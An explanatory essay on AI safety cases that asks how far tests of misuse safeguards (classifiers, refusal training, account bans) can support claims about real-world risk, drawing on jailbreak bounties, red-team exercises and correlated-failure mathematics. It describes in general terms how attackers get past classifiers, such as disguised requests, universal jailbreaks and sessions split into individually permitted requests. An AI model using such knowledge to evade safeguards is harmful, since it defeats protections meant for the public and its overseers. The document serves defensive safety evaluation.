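# At What Level of Detail Can the Claims in an AI Safety Case Be Supported?

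## What is a safety case, and what makes a claim in it narrow or broad?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear plant operators write them to show that they can safely restart a reactor, and railways, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars write them too. Since 2024, companies that build the most capable AI models and some of the public bodies that examine those models have been trying to write them for AI. A narrow claim in a safety case may concern the error rate of one filter on one set of test questions, while a broad claim may concern the chance that a product helps to cause mass deaths. Evidence that settles the narrow claim can be almost no help in settling the broad one.

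### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Traditionally, a company showed that its plant was safe by proving it had followed the design rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal and the operator had to argue, with evidence, that it had met it. The thinking was that the people who build and run a plant know it best, and that written rules fall behind when an industry changes quickly.

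Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a consultancy's short history, attributes the spread of safety cases beyond nuclear power to the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England (1974) and Seveso in Italy (1976). Britain introduced them for railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

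*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes every safety case as having an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. A safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. Its conclusion must concern an outcome, so showing that the design conforms to a standard or that the developer used the best available tests is not enough.

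Safety cases are attractive for AI because the technology moves fast, developers approach safety differently, and an explicit argument gives outsiders something specific to criticise. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced a research programme on safety cases in *Safety cases at AISI*. It reasoned that tests of what a model can do were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the day, but that more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for such models. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes the company's pilot report on sabotage risk as the first document from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control over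 an AI system.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, and the tests before release are one step among many. An AI safety case, by contrast, tends to start once the model exists and to rest on tests that failed to find anything wrong. This is partly because the classic method needs fixed specifications and known ways of failing, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it. This explanation applies less to the filters and banning rules around a model, which a developer can design to meet a requirement.

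There is also an older doubt about whether safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues concede that nobody has produced robust evidence that they do, and the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 drew attention to how easily safety cases turn into paperwork.

### The tree of claims

A safety case is structured like a tree. The top-level claim is the conclusion that the rest of the case has to support. It is broken down into progressively narrower claims, until each is specific enough for a test result or a document to support it. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that the claims on one level should together be equivalent to the claim above them. It adds that evidence has no value until somebody links it to a claim, so a collection of test results is not a safety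 case on its own.

Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) consists of claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more elements, representing the argument with goals, strategies and solutions, and using further symbols for its context, assumptions and justifications.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The claim that the system cannot give attackers meaningful help sits near the top of the argument, and nobody can test it as it stands. It rests on narrower claims near the bottom, such as the claim that the system scored no higher than an apprentice on a particular suite of tasks, which anybody with the suite can check.

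Two kinds of step connect the top-level claim to the evidence at the bottom. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if none of the listed ways of causing harm poses one. This step needs a side-claim that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the system is judged to be bad at finding weaknesses in real software if it fails a test suite. This step needs a side-claim that the suite and the test conditions resemble the real world. A reviewer can challenge a decomposition by thinking of something missing from the list. Substitution is harder to check because it changes the subject, and the test result supports the higher claim only to the extent that the test resembles the real world.

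A safety case's top-level claim is commonly a yes-or-no one, such as "deployment poses no unacceptable risk." Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers can rarely assert this without qualification, which leaves open how confident they should be in it.

### One chatbot, three claims

A hypothetical developer has a chatbot capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, and has put four safeguards around it. Refusal training makes the chatbot decline such requests. An input classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, screens each request before it reaches the chatbot, and an output classifier screens the answer before it reaches the user. The developer also bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. This example is a simplified version of the one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards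 Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which also includes identity checks, cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) and daily repairs.

The developer might make any of these claims about it:

- On a fixed set of 10,000 harmful requests about biological weapons, the input classifier misses fewer than 1%. (A component claim.)
- With all four safeguards running in the live service, no novice who tries for two months gets usable answers to more than 5 of the 50 questions that matter most for making a weapon. (A system claim.)
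- Offering the chatbot to the public for a year adds less than one in ten million to the probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. (An outcome claim.)

The numbers in the first two are invented. The third adapts a threshold from a sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

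| | Component claim | System claim | Outcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One request | One user | One year of deployment |
| Population | 10,000 test items | Real traffic on the live service | The world with the chatbot, compared with the world without it |
| Adversary | Whoever wrote the test items | A novice who keeps trying and learns from failure | Anyone who might attempt an attack with the chatbot's help |
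| Time span | One test run | Two months for each user, for as long as the service runs | A year |
| Quantity | Share of errors | Useful answers obtained | Added probability of mass deaths |
| Observation that would refute it | 100 or more misses on the set | One novice with six usable answers | In practice, an attack on that scale that would not have happened without the chatbot |

It is tempting to read the columns as small, medium and large versions of one claim. A little arithmetic shows why they are not. Suppose that the 1% miss rate also held for real requests, and that every try were an independent draw. A user who could send 100 harmful requests would get at least one past the input classifier with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Now let the developer ban each account at its fifth flagged request. The probability drops to 1 − 0.99^5, about 5%. If the same user can open twenty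 accounts, it goes back up to 63%. The classifier is identical in all three cases. What varies is how many tries a person gets, and no test of the classifier measures that. (Nor is one request past one filter a weapon, of course. The other safeguards still stand in the way, and so does the laboratory work.)

The chatbot's adversary also changes, which distinguishes it from many systems for which engineers have written safety cases. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that carries a neural network for spotting wildfires. The engineers start from the hazard that the emergency services miss a fire, and use it to derive requirements for the alert system. For example, the system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures in the area of interest, and raise the alarm within three hours of a fire starting. Those requirements then determine what the network has to achieve,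 so the 95% figure is justified by the hazard above it in the tree. The figure also has a fairly stable meaning, because fires do not adapt to evade the detector. But people who want help with a weapon look for ways past a chatbot's safeguards, so a miss rate measured on last month's prompts may be a poor guide to the miss rate on phrasing that users discover next month.

Clymer and colleagues make these gaps visible by giving them separate claims. In their tree, the test requests have to be representative of what real users would ask. The red team, whom the developer engages to get around the safeguards, has to be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, with comparable resources and good incentives. The model has to behave the same way in the test as it will in deployment. To cover the time span, the developer has to keep the safeguards in place and correct any rise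 in risk within about a month of noticing it. To convert hours of effort into expected harm, the developer has to estimate how long would-be attackers would persist and how often they would succeed. All of these claims could be false even if the input classifier scored perfectly on its 10,000 items.

Broader claims are also harder to refute. Anyone with the test set can refute the component claim in an afternoon. A single counterexample refutes the system claim, whether it comes from a real user or from a red-team member who keeps to a novice's skills and budget, but a real user who gets past every safeguard may leave no trace for the developer to find. Experience is nearly useless for checking the outcome claim. If the chatbot added one in ten thousand to the annual probability of an attack, a thousand times the stated limit, there would still be a 99.99% chance that it caused no attack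 that year. An actual attack would count heavily against the claim, but investigators would have to establish what the attackers could have done without the chatbot. Before an attack, anyone who wants to dispute the outcome claim has to challenge the claims that support it.

### Unable, prevented or trusted

How much of the tree a developer has to build depends on the type of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments by what is supposed to prevent the harm. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but that safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even if it had the chance, because it reliably behaves as intended. The paper adds deference,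 or relying on the judgment of credible AI advisers, for when systems have become too complex for people to assess.

Inability is the simplest of these arguments. Where it holds, the classifier's miss rate hardly matters, because a chatbot with no useful knowledge of weapons can safely answer any question about them. The developer in the running example can no longer make this argument. Real developers have begun to lose it too, and in 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards for a new model. The example is therefore mainly a control argument. Refusal training is a borderline case because it works by changing the model's own behaviour, although Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues list it among the safeguards. The example still needs some inability claims because, as the AI Security Institute points out, an argument from misuse safeguards must also show that the model is not capable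 enough to cause harm intentionally.

A board or a regulator deciding whether to release the chatbot needs the outcome claim, or something close to it, but most of the tests that a developer can run and repeat provide evidence about components. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the existing tests of safeguards a "patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks which measurements of a safeguard, and which thresholds on them, would correspond to a given level of risk. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list the wording of the top-level claim among the open problems in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* It is therefore an open question how far up the tree of claims the evidence can reach, and what a developer has to assume to support the claims above that point.

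## What can tests of a single classifier establish?

The developer in the running example claims that its input classifier misses fewer than 1% of 10,000 harmful requests. It can settle this by running the test and counting the misses. But the developer wants to know how often the classifier would miss harmful requests from real users, so it must treat the test set as a sample of those requests. Estimating that rate takes only simple arithmetic if the test items resemble real harmful requests, the labels are right, the classifier and its traffic stay the same, and nobody adapts their requests to get past the classifier. When the classifier guards against people who want to build weapons, all four conditions are doubtful, especially the last.

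### Counting misses in a random sample

A classifier's false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag. Some developers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. In the best case, the developer draws test items independently and at random from a huge pool of real harmful requests. If the classifier misses a share p of the pool, the chance that it misses none of n test items is (1 − p)^n.

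Suppose the classifier misses none of 300 test items. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero, because a classifier with a small miss rate could catch all 300 by luck. The usual upper bound is the value of p that gives a 5% chance of no misses. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n items with no misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires 3,000 items without a miss, and 0.01% requires 30,000.

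A developer who always used this method would set its bound too low at most one time in twenty. That error rate describes the method, and the probability that this particular classifier is under its bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

The same reasoning applies when there are some misses. With 5 misses in 1,000 items, the best estimate of the miss rate is 0.5%. The upper bound is about 1.05%, the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing five or fewer misses. So this developer cannot quite claim a rate below 1%, although the rate it observed was half that. With 10,000 items, it could make the claim with up to about 83 misses. With 99 misses, the rate on the test set would still be below 1%, but the result would not support the same claim about the pool.

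A developer can also get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so a miss rate means little without the share of harmless traffic that the classifier blocks at the same setting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first prototype resisted attack well but would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to the company's chatbot.

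### Where the test items come from

No developer has a complete set of the harmful requests its users send. It can read the requests that its classifier flagged, but the harmful ones it missed are unlabeled among millions of other conversations, and finding them would take a better classifier. Developers therefore test with harmful requests that they write themselves, generate with a model, or reuse from earlier red-teaming.

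The mix matters because the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates for different kinds of request. A classifier that misses no plainly worded requests and 10% of disguised ones would miss 0.5% of a test set in which 5% of the items are disguised. If half of real harmful requests are disguised, it would miss 5% of all real harmful requests. Adding more test items with the same mix would tighten the bound around 0.5% without moving it closer to 5%.

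Sharma and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of items matters. When they paid people to extract answers to ten dangerous questions, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. For a later version of the classifiers, they built an automated test of 5,681 attempts to get information on chemical weapons, using techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. With that many items, the margin of sampling error is about half a percentage point. The greater uncertainty is whether a real attacker would send anything similar, and more items from the same generator would not reduce that uncertainty.

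Test items can also be less independent than they look. If a developer makes 300 items by rewording 30 prompts ten times each, and the classifier treats all versions of a prompt alike, it has in effect been tested on 30 items, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%. The developer also shouldn't use the test items to tune the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined two classifiers and chose the weights that gave the fewest successful attacks on the test data. That tends to make the result look better than it is, though probably not by much here, since equal weights did nearly as well.

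### What counts as a miss

Suppose 1% of the developer's 10,000 "harmful" requests are really harmless, and the classifier correctly lets them through. It will appear to miss 100 harmful requests and will fail its target even if it made no mistakes. Labelling errors in the other direction hide misses. If the grader overlooks one real miss in five, 3,000 items with no recorded misses give an upper bound on the miss rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

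To grade the answers that attackers obtained, Sharma and colleagues had a language model compare them with key points from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers, and the researchers thought the answers in those reports were much less useful than their scores implied.

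Better graders would not settle what "harmful" means. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, guarded by a set of classifiers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon also got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic responds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the behaviour falls in a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The classifiers therefore let through something they were set to block, but by Anthropic's account it was not dangerous. Whether this was a miss depends on whether the developer counts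 everything the classifiers were set to block or only what is dangerous.

The right label can even change while the request stays the same. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists the requests it wants the classifiers to block, including requests to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. When a competitor widely releases a model that can find some of those vulnerabilities, requests to find them stop being harmful by this definition.

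Labelling requests one at a time can also overlook sessions that end in a working exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor released in September, describes an exercise in which testers from the firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. Four of those ten sessions nevertheless ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. A request-by-request test using Anthropic's labels would have recorded no misses in any of them.

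### Old results and new classifiers

Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and they blocked almost all questions about biology. Two months later, the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology "fallbacks", in which the system hands a flagged request to a weaker model, by about 85%. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research. But a miss rate measured before August applies to the old classifier, which is no longer in use.

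Retraining can also produce very narrow claims. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This result is useful, but it covers a single technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block others. Traffic also changes, even if the classifier stays the same. For example, a launch in a new country might bring in languages that were rare in the test set.

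### When the sender chooses the request

Unlike the wildfires in the satellite example, people who want help with a weapon choose the classifier's inputs. Whoever sends the requests determines q(x), the share of requests that are of kind x, and the classifier determines m(x), the probability that it misses a request of that kind. The miss rate is the sum of q(x)m(x) over all kinds.

A test measures the average miss rate under the developer's own q. An attacker looks for a kind of request with a high m and then sends only that. Suppose one style of wording always gets through and accounts for one in 10,000 test items. If the classifier catches everything else, its expected miss rate on the test is 0.01%, but its miss rate is 100% on requests from an attacker who discovers this wording and uses only that. A claim about a classifier's miss rate therefore has to specify the mix of requests it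 applies to.

For this reason, developers increasingly test with attackers who adapt to the responses they get. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a fixed set of harmful hacking requests, meaning they catch essentially all of them, so the test can no longer be used to tell a good classifier from a better one. The company therefore also uses an automated attacker that can make 400 calls, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 against this attacker.

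Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1, and each of their results is a rate for one attacker with one budget. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from the model alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, got useful information on 2 of 200 questions, both of which also had legitimate uses.

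Public league tables also provide little evidence about any single classifier, because the tests behind them cover the whole guarded model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and found a chance of 2.9% for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 6.2% and 5.7%. These figures are good for comparing models under a common set of attacks, but an attacker with better techniques would succeed more often against both models.

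### From one request to one attacker

Even a correct miss rate covers only a single request, and a person's chance of getting at least one harmful request past the classifier grows with the number of tries, as the earlier example with banned accounts showed. At a miss rate of 0.5%, somebody who sends 500 harmful requests has about a 92% chance of at least one miss, if the tries are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the classifier would need a miss rate of about 0.01%. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 29,000 test items without a miss.

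One person's attempts are rarely independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose that one attacker in twenty knows a technique that works 10% of the time, and that the other nineteen never succeed. The average miss rate is still 0.5%. After 500 requests each, only about 5% of the attackers have got anything through, compared with 92% under independence. But those who do succeed get about 50 answers each, whereas under independence the average attacker would get two or three. That difference could matter a great deal to somebody who needs many answers to complete a project.

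Learning by attackers has the opposite effect. An attacker whose first 100 requests fail learns something about what the classifier catches, so the 101st may have a better chance of getting through than the first. Attackers can also share what they learn. An estimate that applies the miss rate from a fixed test to every request would then understate the danger.

Results from Gray Swan's public contests look much more like the work of a few skilled attackers than like independent draws. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have had a break. Only 1,179 people did, about 26%, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the gap must come from participants who gave up early and from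 differences between the models, but this pattern would be hard to produce without large differences in skill or reusable techniques.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers under attack comes from Anthropic's own researchers. To test the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all questions in a domain. They offered up to $15,000 for one that got the model to answer all ten of their questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none showed the guarded model answering all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

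The researchers then tested a random sample of the attackers' queries against different combinations of safeguards. Without any safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the queries. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is surprisingly low for an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues suspect that attackers had often changed the meaning of the question while trying to get past the filters. If so, many of the sampled queries could never have worked. As a share of only the queries that succeeded against the unprotected model, the final rate is about 3% instead of 0.5%.

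Cunningham and colleagues tested four later designs and counted "high-risk" techniques. A technique was high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The last column below adds one-sided 95% upper bounds, calculated as if all attempts were independent.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk techniques found | Per 100,000 attempts | Upper bound per 100,000 |
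|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The production version has the lowest rate. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk technique, which took 30 hours to discover. But the evidence that it is more robust than the oldest design is weaker than the rates suggest. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk techniques on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties also differed in their payments and questions, and the designs guarded different models. The saving in computing power is much clearer, since the production version needs about 3.5% as much as the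 oldest design.

These figures cannot be used as a miss rate because they count techniques, and one technique that works may get hundreds of requests through. Four of the 13 techniques that defeated the oldest design got answers to all eight questions. That design was developed from the 2025 prototype, against which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, while its descendant refused 0.073%, so some of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so much.

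### What a quiet bounty is worth

Anthropic now pays for attacks all year round. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a programme in which approved hackers get free access to a test version of the model and try to make it answer eight harmful biology questions. The company pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for partial ones. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers have been active each month. The company generally runs a separate bounty on a significantly changed classifier before deploying it.

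If 100 hackers worked for three months and nobody reported a universal jailbreak, that would make 300 hacker-months without a report. By the rule of three again, a hacker of this kind would have at most about a 1% chance of finding and reporting one in a month, with 95% confidence. This is evidence about a unit closer to the one that matters, but the bound is fairly weak. It would allow for ten successes if 1,000 equally skilled people attacked the model for a month.

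The word "reporting" is important here because somebody who finds a universal jailbreak can also use it, sell it or keep it secret. Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty would be less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and it hires firms to look for black markets. Those searches have found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but the company says it is hard to tell whether there are none or the searchers could not get in.

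A bounty can also miss jailbreaks because the hackers are not good enough. In the bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' two-filter design, no participant found a technique that answered all the target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the design, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer could check how sensitive its bounty is by putting a known weakness back into the test version and measuring how long the hackers take to find it.

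By February 2026, Anthropic's bounty and other outside testing had found several jailbreaks. The company had fixed all but the most recent, although more slowly than it had hoped. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable. The finds show that the classifiers had real weaknesses, but also that the bounty's participants can find such weaknesses and will report them. If the same participants later reported no jailbreaks, that would be stronger evidence of the classifiers' robustness than if they had never found any.

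### The strongest claim about one classifier

With random sampling, careful labels and a well-paid bounty, the developer in the running example could support a claim like the following, which uses invented numbers.

> We tested version 7 of the input classifier at the threshold where it blocks 0.1% of ordinary traffic. It missed none of 3,000 requests that we drew independently and at random from a documented pool of harmful biology requests. Two specialists labelled every request under our written definition of harm, and we used none of the requests to train or tune the classifier. If the labels are right, its miss rate on this pool is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Over three months, 100 testers a month also attacked this version, which was the only filter in front of the model. We told them how it works and offered up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak on eight set questions. They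 reported none. If each month's work by one tester counts as an independent trial, the chance that a similar tester finds and reports one in a month is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Both results apply only to this version, threshold and definition of harm. We make no claim about requests from outside the pool, or about attackers who are more skilled, more patient or better equipped than our testers.

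## Do well-tested safeguards add up to a well-tested system?

Suppose the developer in the running example tests its output classifier, refusal training and account bans as thoroughly as its input classifier. It now has four well-supported component claims, but it still needs to support the system claim that no novice who tries for two months gets usable answers to more than 5 of the 50 questions that matter most. The usual method is to multiply the safeguards' miss rates, but the product understates how often requests get past all four if the safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, or if some requests never reach them.

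### The case for layers

If one classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, and a second misses 5% of whatever the first lets through, only 0.25% get past both. A third such classifier would reduce this to about 0.01%. Engineers call the use of several protections, any of which might fail, defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed on the same occasions, in which case nine of them would be useless. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth when they describe their approaches to safety.

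Multiplying miss rates also saves a great deal of testing. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 600 test items without a miss to show that a classifier's miss rate is below 0.5%. If two classifiers pass this test, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.0025%. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take about 120,000 items without one that both classifiers miss. The assumption of independence therefore replaces more than 119,000 test items. Checking that the joint miss rate is as low as independence predicts would take the same 120,000 items, so a developer who checked would save no testing.

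Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, raised this problem for software that must be extremely reliable in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it were too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### When layers miss the same requests

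Some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others, so multiplying two classifiers' miss rates can understate the share of requests that both miss. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise, and each classifier misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the sender has disguised them, and each classifier misses 41% of those. Each classifier then misses 5% overall, and multiplying those rates gives 0.25%. But the share that both miss is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, which is nearly seven times as high.

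The classifiers in this example do not influence each other, but 82% of the requests that get past the first one are hard. The second classifier therefore receives a much harder mix than it did in its own test, and misses 34% of it instead of 5%. Adding a third classifier of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate to 0.7%, which is still about 55 times the rate obtained by multiplying the three individual miss rates. An attacker who has learned to send only hard requests would get about 17% of them past the first two classifiers.

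Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The system should be very reliable if the teams make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that condition. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

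Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, whereas about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less effective than the theory predicts, but explicitly did not conclude that it is useless. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment anyway, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

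*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the entrance test came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Voting barely reduced the failures that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, a group of three failed 419 times and a single program 429 times.

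The mathematics behind these results was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) stand for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result of multiplying the averages. The second measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, so it is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In the example with easy and hard requests, the squared mean is 0.25% and the variance is 1.44%, which add up to the 1.7% above.

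The formula describes programs from a single population, such as students with similar training. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) also describes an extension for programs built by different methods. The covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the input classifier still misses 1% of easy requests and 41% of hard ones, but the output classifier misses 5.4% of the answers to easy requests and 1% of the answers to hard ones. Each misses 5% overall, but together they miss 0.09%, which is less than if they failed independently. This is the best argument for an output classifier, because a sender can disguise a question, but the answer may have to be fairly plain to be useful.

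How a developer maintains its classifiers can undo some of this advantage. Popov and Littlewood point out that some kinds of testing make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike. If a developer repairs both classifiers after every red-team exercise, using the same list of successful attacks, the two may end up sharing whatever weaknesses the red team did not find.

### Measuring layers together

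*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how well safeguards work in combination when they check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. On 560 actions that a safeguard should block, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, so adding the second judge roughly halved the miss rate instead of dividing it by ten. Pairing a judge with a list of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent.

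Yang then added more rules to the list, which cut its miss rate by a fifth. But any three of the study's four judges together would have caught every action that the new rules caught. Testing the list alone would have shown a clear improvement even though the system as a whole had not improved at all. Dung and Mai make a similar point from theory, arguing that a weaker technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than a stronger one that fails in the same circumstances.

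Nobody was trying to beat these safeguards, however, and a person who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from a domain they did not target. Some judges referred doubtful actions to a human. A referral counts as a catch only if the system has a human to review it, and Yang found that counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions.

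Two language models are an obvious choice for a developer that wants two classifiers, but there is some reason to expect them to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. If this carries over to classifiers, two highly accurate ones may share a larger proportion of their misses than two less accurate ones.

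A given amount of correlation also does more damage when the classifiers are good. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate of two layers as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example with easy and hard requests, ρ is about 0.3. If both miss rates fall from 5% to 0.5% and ρ stays at 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.15%. Multiplication gives 0.0025%, so it is now wrong by a factor of about 60 instead of 7.

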